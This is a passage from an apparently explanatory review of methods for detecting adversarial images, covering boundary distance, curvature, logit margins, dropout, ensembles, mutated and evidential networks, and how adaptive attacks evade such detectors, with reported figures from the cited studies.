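No single statistic worked in every case, so He and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine them. It takes the sorted list of distances and the first three purity scores, and classifies the image as adversarial or standard. They trained one version on Carlini-Wagner images and another on OptMargin images, and tested each on both attacks.

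| Image classifier | Detector trained on | False alarms | Carlini-Wagner detected | OptMargin detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | Carlini-Wagner | 1.0% | 99.0% | 25.9% |
| | OptMargin | 9.6% | 99.4% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | Carlini-Wagner | 2.6% | 98.0% | 60.2% |
| | OptMargin | 10.3% | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Carlini-Wagner | 5.3% | 96.8% | 43.2% |
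| | OptMargin | 8.4% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 97.6% | 48.2% |
| | OptMargin | 3.6% | 100% | 98.8% |

The detector is good at recognising the attack it was trained on. But the versions trained on Carlini-Wagner images missed between 40% and 74% of the OptMargin images, so a defender would need examples of the right attack in advance. Training on OptMargin images generalises better to other attacks, but raises the false alarm rate to as much as 10%.

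The CIFAR-10 figures are also imprecise. He et al. started with 100 test images and kept only those that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The percentages for the adversarially trained network are consistent with 83 remaining images. Finding no false alarms among 83 images is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

FGSM images gave much worse results, even when the detector trained on them. It caught 87% on MNIST with 7% false alarms, and 67% on CIFAR-10 with 20% false alarms. In a small ImageNet test, it caught 59% with 39% false alarms, not far from guessing. On the same ImageNet pictures, it caught every Carlini-Wagner image with 1% false alarms. The surroundings of an image are therefore much more useful for detecting a minimum-norm attack like Carlini-Wagner than a single large step like FGSM.

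He et al. compared their detector with Cao and Gong's majority vote, but not with the classifier's ordinary confidence. The missing comparison matters because a Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$ can leave a near-tie that is visible in a single run of the classifier.

The search was slowest for ordinary images on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, taking around 70 seconds per image on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. It ends as soon as the label changes, so it finishes quickly for images near a boundary and takes longest for ordinary images, which make up nearly all the traffic in most systems. Searching in fewer directions would save time, and He and colleagues expect this to work well as long as the directions still capture the spread of distances and classes.

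### Farther from the boundary than the original

Roth and colleagues, whose noise test detected most PGD images, also measured how far those images were from the boundary. They used DeepFool and added a binary search to locate the boundary exactly. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones. A detector that flagged images close to the boundary would therefore tend to flag natural images rather than adversarial ones.

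They also followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. On average, the wrong class overtook the original class 43% of the way along. The remaining 57% of the path is 1.33 times as long as the first part, close to the ratio of 1.37 between the two distances.

PGD uses its whole perturbation budget. A change of 8/255 to each of 3,072 pixel values can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than six times the 0.27 enough to change the label of an average image.

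An older MNIST experiment shows the same overshoot. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance to a neural network's boundary along the direction of a one-step gradient attack. The distance averaged 1.64, but the attack moved each image by 5. The adversarial image would then be about 3.4 from the point where that line crosses the boundary, roughly twice as far as the original.

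The type of attack also affects where an adversarial image lies in the network's hidden layers. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022), PGD changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner. Pócoš and colleagues found each adversarial image's nearest training images in every hidden layer, counting only those from the correct class and the wrongly predicted one. Carlini-Wagner images often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer. On two of the three networks, nearly all the neighbours of PGD images came from the wrong class after several layers. On the third, a convolutional MNIST network, this happened only at the end.

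The distances that He et al. and Roth et al. report do not really conflict. He et al.'s clearest results are for images that an attack left at the boundary, whereas Roth et al. studied images that an attack pushed past it.

The two groups also measured different distances. DeepFool looks for the nearest point of the boundary, whereas random directions show how far away the boundary is in general. An adversarial image can be slightly farther from its nearest boundary than the original image is and still have the original class on more sides. Roth and colleagues found such a pattern when they averaged the classifier's output over random sideways steps from PGD images. The wrong class occupied a cone surrounded by the original class. This explains how their noise test could work on images that weren't especially close to a boundary.

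### How close standard images already are

Distance is a weak signal for another reason too, which is that standard images also lie close to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured this for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They used an optimiser to find the shortest change that altered the label, then the shortest such change at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions per image. The accuracies they report for a ResNet-50 imply these counts:

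| L2 distance | Images with a boundary within it, ordinary training | Images with a boundary within it, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 0.25 | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 2 | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

On the network with ordinary training, nearly every standard image lies within 0.25 of the boundary. A distance score could still pick out images that lie almost exactly on the boundary, but this narrow range leaves little room to separate anything else. Adversarial training spreads the standard images over a much wider range of distances, which leaves more room for other inputs to fall below them but also makes some standard images look far more vulnerable than others.

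The boundary is nearby in more than one direction. For 89 of the 100 images, even the tenth direction reached it within 0.25. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and random mixtures of these directions usually met the boundary at similar distances. They excluded mixtures that could reach the boundary only with impossible pixel values, which made up as much as 60% of the mixtures on the network with ordinary training. The averages therefore leave out many of the more distant crossings.

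They also recorded which classes lay across the boundary. Adversarial training made the mix of classes more even for eight of the ten original classes on the ResNet-50, and for six of ten on the larger WideResNet-70-16. The number of competing classes around a standard image therefore depends partly on the network's training, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

These measurements date from November 2026, but both architectures are from 2020 or earlier and the images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the results don't show how close the boundary is in larger, newer vision models.

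### Which way the boundary bends

The shape of the boundary might separate the two groups if distance can't. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that the boundary near a natural image tends to bend away from the image in the few directions where it curves strongly. The competing class bulges towards the image like the surface of a ball. A minimum-norm attack moves the image just inside the bulge, where the same boundary curves around it, so the sign of the average curvature should flip.

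To measure it, let $F$ be the logit of a competing class minus the logit of the predicted class, so that the boundary is where $F = 0$. At a point on the boundary, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, and let $P$ be the projection that removes any movement straight across the boundary. The average curvature is then, up to a constant factor very close to 1,

$$\bar\kappa = \mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\frac{v^\top P H P\, v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}\right]$$

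where $v$ is a random direction of length 1. It should be negative for a natural image and positive for one just past the boundary. (One table in the 2017 paper has the signs the other way round, as they would be if one subtracted the logits in the opposite order.)

On two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign was as expected for 97% and 94% of the original images, and for 96% and 93% of the images that DeepFool had altered. Used alone as a detector, the sign would catch about 95% of the altered images and falsely flag about 5% of the originals.

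Finding the boundary for every image takes time, so the practical version of the detector computes the curvature at the image itself, assuming the boundary is close. It averages the curvature over random directions and all competing classes, and flags the image if the average is above a threshold. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, it was more than 95% accurate with the best threshold. The class with the highest curvature also served as a guess at the original label, and was right for 92% of the altered images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

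This detector relies even more than the others on the attack being minimum-norm. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the DeepFool changes by two or five, the detector's accuracy fell. An image well past the boundary may be closest to a different part of it, where the curvature may not have the opposite sign. Curvature is also awkward to calculate for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. One has to estimate curvature from differences in the gradient or use a smoother network.

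The curvature finding itself seems solid. The 2018 version of *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* reports the asymmetry for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Paiton and colleagues, using a separately derived formula and smooth networks, also found mostly negative average curvature near natural images after ordinary training, and a much flatter boundary after adversarial training. They didn't test a detector, but a curvature-based detector should have less curvature to measure when the boundary is flatter.

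Fawzi and colleagues found that different images share many of the curved directions, and collected 200 shared directions for a CIFAR-10 network. Noise within these 200 changed labels far more often than noise of the same length outside them. About 60% of the length of adversarial changes lay within these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. Sampling only these directions might reveal more of the nearby boundary than sampling all 3,072, though Fawzi and colleagues didn't try this as a detector.

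### The logit margin as a stand-in for distance

All these searches need many runs of the classifier, or its gradients. A single run gives the logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second-highest, and this might show how far away the boundary is. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues tested when it does in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024). They call a network margin-consistent if it ranks images in the same order by logit margin as by distance to the boundary. They prove that a threshold on the logit margin can perfectly separate the images within any chosen distance of the boundary from the rest if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

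Real networks come fairly close. Ngnawé and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack to estimate the L-infinity distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For 17 of 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.82. A value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. The 13 CIFAR-100 networks scored between 0.74 and 0.85, and five ImageNet networks between 0.63 and 0.78. The lowest ImageNet score came from the only vision transformer of the five, but transformers on the smaller datasets scored up to 0.81.

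The two exceptions, networks with $\tau$ at 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods meant to push the boundary away from the training images. Such training may increase the distance without increasing the logit margin to match. For these networks, a small extra network learned a better score from the classifier's features, which raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62.

On the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the logit margin identified images within 8/255 of the boundary with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. At a threshold that caught 95% of these images, it wrongly flagged 13% to 33% of the rest. The images to be caught were unaltered ones whose predicted class an attacker could change. Ngnawé and colleagues stress that finding them is a different task from detecting images that someone has already altered. They limited the study to adversarially trained networks because on an ordinary network an attack can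 change the prediction for almost every image.

Their data do include adversarial images, which the minimum-norm attack produced while measuring distances. On 27 of 31 networks, 99% of these images had a logit margin below 0.2, while the thresholds for flagging a vulnerable image ranged from 1.2 to 11. On the remaining four, the margins were larger but still below the threshold. For adversarially trained networks, one run of the classifier is therefore enough to see that such an image is almost on the boundary, and a search in 1,000 directions is worth the extra computation only if it provides something more. Checking the margin may fail after a fixed-budget attack, which can leave the wrong class with a large margin.

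## Tests that vary the model instead of the input

Another way to sample is to keep the input fixed and change the classifier. A small change to a network's weights moves its decision boundary, and inputs near the boundary change label first.

"Near" has a slightly different meaning here. Let $g$ be the logit margin at an input $x$, with gradients $\nabla_x g$ for the pixels and $\nabla_w g$ for the weights. If $g$ changes roughly linearly, the smallest pixel change and the smallest weight change that put $x$ on the boundary have lengths of about

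$$\frac{g}{\|\nabla_x g\|_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g}{\|\nabla_w g\|_2}$$

Varying the model and varying the input can give different results. Where the margin changes quickly with the pixels but slowly with the weights, a tiny change to an image changes its label, even though most altered networks give the original image the same label. So an adversarial input could be close to the boundary in pixels and still keep its label when a detector varies the network.

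### Three ways to vary a network

Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input several times, and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, approximates a Bayesian average over all plausible settings of the weights.

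A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Five networks take five times as much training as one, but they differ more than dropout copies do. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites an analysis in which Durasov and colleagues attribute dropout's weaker results to the high correlation between its predictions.

Mutation takes a finished network and damages it slightly, for example by shuffling some of its weights. It needs no further training.

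### Overlap and disagreement

The entropy split for perturbed inputs also works here, with runs of the varied network in place of changed copies. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average output, expected entropy is the mean entropy of the runs, and mutual information is again the difference. Expected entropy is high when each version of the network is undecided, typically because the classes overlap in the data, and mutual information is high when the versions disagree. Suppose a digit classifier makes four runs with dropout, and each run divides all the probability between "7" and "1":

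| Input | Probability of "7" in the four runs | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.301 | 0.086 | 0.215 |
| Confident mistake | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 |

The ambiguous digit lies on a boundary that all the versions share, and its mutual information is 0. In real runs, the probabilities would vary a little, say between 0.49 and 0.51. About half of the runs would then change the label, so counting changed labels would flag this digit, but its mutual information would stay too close to 0 to flag it.

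Neither predictive entropy nor mutual information detects a confident mistake. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so any input with low predictive entropy also has low mutual information. Attacks tend to produce such inputs as a side effect, because raising the probability of the wrong class towards 1 lowers the entropy.

They tested the split by blending pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. The first averages the pixels, which superimposes the digits and gives a picture unlike anything in the training data. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and redraws it from them. Averaging those numbers gives a plausible in-between digit. Entropy rose for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the superimposed digits. Mutual information seems to respond more to unfamiliar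 inputs than to nearby boundaries, so a detector that uses it doesn't strictly test whether adversarial inputs lie near a boundary.

Many detectors use a simpler score, the variance of the class probabilities across runs. Smith and Gal show that this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why it works reasonably well.

### Dropout and the strength of the attack

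Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined dropout variance over 50 runs with a second score, kernel density. The density score compares the image's features in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and is low if few of them are similar. They attacked only images that the classifier got right, and ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point. The table shows how often each score moved in the expected direction from the original image to its adversarial version. A score unrelated to the attack would do so about half the time.

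| Attack | Variance rose, MNIST | Variance rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, MNIST | Density fell, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continued past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 92.4% |

The two BIM rows are a useful comparison because they differ only in when the algorithm stops. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change grew from 0.48 to 2.14, and the share of images with increased variance dropped from 83.4% to 4.0%. With the larger change, a detector that flagged high variance would mostly flag the original images instead of the adversarial ones.

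Feinman and colleagues also compared attacked images with images containing random noise of the same size, a control the zoNNscan experiment lacked. On MNIST, 96.6% of Carlini-Wagner images and 79.5% of FGSM images had higher dropout variance than the equally noisy ones. Dropout variance therefore reflects more than the presence of noise, at least for attacks that don't go far past the boundary.

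A logistic regression on both scores reached an overall AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10 it did worst on FGSM images, at 0.72, and best on the BIM images pushed past the boundary, at 0.95, where the density score must have contributed most. Feinman and colleagues fitted the regression to adversarial images from the same attacks they tested it on, although they call the method oblivious to the attack. Attackers who knew about the detector later defeated it.

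In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) varied the attack's budget more gradually. For a sample image under BIM, dropout uncertainty rose with the budget, peaked at about the point where the predicted label changed, and then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call the two ranges the low-confidence and high-confidence intervals. On MNIST, dropout variance detected BIM with an AUROC of 0.93 at a budget of 0.12 per pixel but only 0.60 at 0.30. For Carlini-Wagner, the AUROC stayed at 0.97 to 0.98.

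To cover the high-confidence range, Tuna and colleagues trained a second network to recover the correct class from the classifier's last hidden layer. An image is suspicious if the second network gives a low probability to the classifier's predicted class. At the larger budget, this probability alone had an AUROC of 0.98 against BIM. However, the second network's training data included BIM images.

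On CIFAR-10, by contrast, their AUROC for dropout variance against BIM rose with the budget, from 0.82 to 0.89. This may be because they, too, fitted a logistic regression to labelled adversarial images, and a regression can learn to treat unusually *low* uncertainty as the warning sign. The 4.0% that Feinman and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 suggests that this signal was present.

### False confidence

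Smith and Gal found the same reversal on larger photographs of cats and dogs. They added dropout to the final layers of a pretrained network and ran it 20 times on each image. Against BIM at the smaller of two perturbation budgets, the AUROC was 0.73 for mutual information and 0.07 for predictive entropy. The adversarial images had much lower entropy than the ordinary ones, although the runs disagreed slightly more about them.

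Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information was useful. But an AUROC of 0.07 becomes 0.93, well above 0.73, if the detector flags low scores instead of high ones. Flagging low scores would fail against a minimum-norm attack, whose images have high entropy, but the reversed result does show that the better score depends on how far the attack goes. Against a one-step gradient attack, mutual information was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56.

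The runs shared all the earlier layers, which had no dropout. If an attack turned a cat's features into a dog's in those layers, varying the final layers would reveal little disagreement.

Smith and Gal found a deeper problem when they mapped the uncertainty of an MNIST network over the autoencoder's compressed space. Far from the training data, there were "holes" where the network was confident about pictures that were essentially nonsense, including one it classified as a 2. They attribute the holes to dropout exploring only the area around a single trained solution, when quite different weights may fit the training data equally well. An ensemble of dropout networks with different starting weights filled some of the holes, but they showed this only on a map and did not measure whether it improved detection.

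*VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated data uncertainty from model uncertainty better than dropout and two related methods.

Dropout can still help detect unusual inputs that were not optimised to fool the network. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025), a network trained only on normal data from LiDAR, a laser range sensor, became much more uncertain when the data contained fake points. But those points were spread uniformly at random, so the test is weak evidence of how well dropout would detect an attack that uses the network's gradients.

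### Mutated networks

Wang and colleagues applied the label change rate to mutated networks instead of mutated images. They had four ways to alter a network: replacing some weights with random ones, shuffling the weights of some neurons, swapping neurons within a layer, and reversing the sign of some neurons' weights. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original accuracy. With 500 sign-reversed mutants, the average label change rates were:

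| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to most adversarial images lying near the decision boundary. The MNIST results don't fit this explanation very well. Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, so its images should lie closer to the boundary than those from FGSM, which here changed each pixel by up to 0.35. Yet the FGSM images changed label twice as often. Perhaps the large FGSM changes produced images so unlike the training data that the mutants' labels for them tended to differ.

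The sign-reversed mutants detected the most adversarial images. On MNIST they caught 96.4%, using 74 mutants on average, with a false-alarm rate of 10.3%. On CIFAR-10 they caught 90.6% with 86 mutants, but wrongly flagged 26% of the correctly classified images. Swapping neurons lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 15.4%, but caught only 56.6% of adversarial images and needed 303 mutants. All of these false-alarm rates are too high for routine use.

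Ordinary images also take longer to check. Wang and colleagues use the same sequential test as for mutated images, with both error probabilities at 0.05. For sign-reversed mutants on MNIST, the test compares label change rates of 0.040 and 0.049. These rates are so close that flagging an image takes at least 15 label changes, and clearing one takes at least 320 mutants, even if none of them changes the label. Making a sufficiently accurate mutant took 1 to 16 seconds, but a defender can make mutants in advance. Wang and colleagues give a time of under 0.1 seconds for checking an image with stored mutants.

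### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to measure both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. For each of $C$ classes it outputs an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$, from which one calculates

$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_c$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities that takes the place of an ensemble. With ten classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of 0.1 and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. With 90 units of evidence for "7", its probability is 0.91 and $u$ is 0.1. If the 90 units are split equally between "7" and "1", each has a probability of 0.46, but $u$ is still 0.1 because the total evidence is the same, even though it conflicts.

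*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced the method, reported that it held up better against adversarial changes than earlier approaches. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested it and three other Dirichlet-based methods and found much less protection. Their PGD attacks were designed only to change the label, but predictions on the altered images were about as certain as on the originals. In one example, an image of a frog was classified as a deer or a bird with similar or even greater certainty. Larger changes were also hard to detect. Two of the four methods did better against FGSM.

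The formulas explain part of this. Every $\alpha_c$ is at least 1, so if the predicted class has probability $p$, then

$$u \le \frac{C}{C-1}\,(1-p)$$

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.99, $u$ can't exceed 0.011. An attack that makes the network very confident in a wrong class therefore also forces the uncertainty down, even if the attacker knows nothing about evidential networks.

Newer work changes the training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training and found that several made networks harder to fool but worse at assigning high uncertainty to their mistakes. The paper's alternative trains an evidential network on attacks that distort its evidence as much as possible, and penalises the distortion. If an attack changes no $\log\alpha_c$ by more than $\rho$, it can make the wrong class at most $e^{2\rho}$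 times as probable as the original one. For $\rho = 0.5$ this is a factor of 2.7, so any successful attack would leave a visible near-tie between the two classes. The training encourages small values of $\rho$ but doesn't guarantee them for a new image. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of robustness and uncertainty than the existing methods. However, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of evidential networks can become ineffective, depending on how strongly the training penalises evidence for wrong classes.

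In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) instead use an evidential network as the detector. It receives five measurements, including the label change rate and the average entropy, from ten altered copies of an image, and a separate network also processes the image. The AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM, 0.94 for PGD and 0.87 for an unfamiliar combination of PGD with rotation and scaling. Replacing the evidential network with an ordinary softmax classifier lowered the overall AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86. The evidential network's advantage is hard to interpret because Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained it only on clean images, but it has to distinguish five types of attack, which it couldn't learn from clean images alone.

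A network can also learn when to abstain. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*, attached classifiers with a "don't know" option to a network's last three layers. This method rejected 10% of clean images and detected at least 89.8% of adversarial images from every white-box attack except PGD, for which the average was only about 65%.

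### Varying the input or the model

Wang and colleagues compared the AUROC of their sign-reversed mutants with figures for two other detectors:

| Attack | Dropout and density | Changed inputs | Mutated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 0.906 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| JSMA, MNIST | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Carlini-Wagner, MNIST | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.958 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 |
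| JSMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.973 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 |

Changing the input was slightly better against FGSM, and changing the network was clearly better against JSMA and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. The dropout figures are identical to those Feinman and colleagues published for their own networks, so small differences from that column mean little.

A more careful comparison comes from medical imaging. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested how well different scores find wrongly classified pixels in ordinary, unattacked images. They varied the input with flips and similar transformations, and varied the model with dropout or an ensemble of five networks. The AUROC for the variance of the outputs was:

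| Images | Dropout, 6 runs | Dropout, 50 runs | Changed inputs, 6 runs | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels (DRIVE) | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| Retinal vessels (FIVES) | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Skin lesions | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Bowel polyps | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

With equal numbers of runs, changing the input beat dropout in all 24 main comparisons, by 0.035 on average. With 50 runs, dropout matched it on one dataset and beat it on another. On two datasets, the ensemble was significantly better than changing the input, but it was significantly worse on DRIVE, which had only 16 training images.

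*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* suggests a reason for dropout's weakness. Errors are common along object edges and in thin structures, where changing the input often makes predictions disagree strongly even when dropout shows only moderate uncertainty.

Maganti and Gowda also compared changing the input with using the confidence from a single run, a comparison that most of the adversarial studies omit. Changing the input gave a better AUROC in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and the single run was better in the other two. The average advantage of changing the input was small.

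## Tests against attackers who know the detector

An informed attacker knows how the detector works and optimises an input to both fool the classifier and get a low score from the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows its type and training but not its parameters. Defenders can't count on secrecy, and Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, cite the old rule of cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

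An adversarial input has to be close to the original and get the wrong label, but it doesn't have to be near a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows changes several times as long as the average distance that Roth and colleagues measured from a natural image to the boundary. In principle, an attacker could therefore move an image across the boundary and keep going until it is as far from the boundary as a natural image would be.

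### Ten detectors and dropout uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them with attacks that took the detector into account. Five detectors made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detection method to defeat. When the attacker didn't know about it, the detector caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it, but a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated how well the detector resists attack.

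Evading the detector required larger changes. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible.

Dropout makes the attack harder because the attacker can't predict which units will be off, so the image has to fool many versions of the network. This is about as hard as fooling a network with unknown parameters, so hiding the parameters as well adds little protection. On MNIST, images made for one network also fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

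Evading kernel density, the other score that Feinman and colleagues proposed, required slightly larger changes to MNIST images than evading dropout did, averaging 3.81. On CIFAR-10, kernel density failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did. Feinman and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse, with density falling for 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner images. The score's results seem to depend heavily on the network or the attack settings.

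### Region voting

He et al. designed the OptMargin attack to defeat Cao and Gong's majority vote over a cube. The table shows how often the vote gave the correct class on networks with ordinary training.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 93% | 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 5% | 16% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from only 100 images each, so the true accuracy on MNIST could be as high as 5%, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 94 points. He et al. also used 100 samples per vote, while Cao and Gong used 1,000. More samples would give a more precise estimate of each class's share of the cube, but wouldn't change which class has the largest share. With adversarial training, the vote was still right for only 10% of OptMargin images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

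A detector that compares the vote with the ordinary prediction would probably fail too, because both would usually give the same wrong class. It could still catch images whose vote went to a third class, but the accuracy figures don't show how common such images are.

He and colleagues built their own detector, which uses boundary distances and adjacent classes. After training on OptMargin images, it caught most of them. But OptMargin was designed to fool the vote, not this detector, and they leave open whether an attacker could imitate the boundaries around standard images more closely.

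### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues tested their own log-odds detector against an informed attacker, using images designed to keep their wrong label under the detector's noise. On the wide residual network, the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and the false-alarm rate was 4.5%. The detector did better on the two simpler networks, with detection rates of 75.5% and 81.3% and false-alarm rates of 2.8% and 4.1%. Roth and colleagues presented the 71.4% as an improvement on the 2% detection rate for dropout uncertainty. However, the 2% came from an attack that Carlini and Wagner had revised after a failed first attempt, so the comparison may reflect the quality of the attacks more than that of the detectors.

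Two later evaluations support this reading. Hosseini and colleagues confirmed that the detector works against attackers who don't know about it, catching up to 99.9% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught between 49% and 88% of images from the kind of informed attack that Roth and colleagues had used, depending on the noise level. A better attack with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced this to at most 2.2% and still fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The detection rate was then below the false-alarm rate, so the detector was less likely to flag an adversarial image than an unmodified one.

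*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested Roth and colleagues' detector with Roth and colleagues' own code and the same budget. The detector caught 17% of images from the first attack when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it used ten. A stronger version of the attack always fooled the classifier and was never detected. Using ten noise sources requires thousands of runs per image, but it also requires more lenient thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate fixed, which helped the attacker.

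The failure makes sense if one rearranges the log-odds score. For the predicted class $a$ and another class $b$, the average gain of $b$ under noise is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g_{ab}] = \big[z_a(x)-z_b(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_a(x+\eta)-z_b(x+\eta)\big]$$

This score is the lead of $a$ without noise minus its average lead with noise. Suppose a standard image has a lead of 8 that noise reduces to 7.5, for a score of 0.5. A minimum-norm image might have a lead of 0.1 that noise turns into a deficit of 3, for a score of 3.1. A PGD image might have an unusually large lead of 20 that noise reduces to 14, for a score of 6. The minimum-norm image stands out because it is unstable, and the PGD image stands out because the classifier is overconfident. But an adversarial image whose lead falls from 8 to 7.5 has the same score as the standard image, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such images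 exist within the budget.

Training the detector on the new attacks didn't protect it from attacks aimed at the retrained version. Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network on the logits of images from their attack, and it caught 62.7% of such images with a 5% false alarm rate. When they attacked this detector directly, it caught 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, it caught 83.1% of images from the original attack but only 2.9% from an attack aimed at the final version.

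Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial inputs, which is a broad claim for an experiment on one network and one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to give an image the logits of another class when the classifier is adversarially trained, and they leave open how well the log-odds test would work on such a classifier.

### Combining noise with distance

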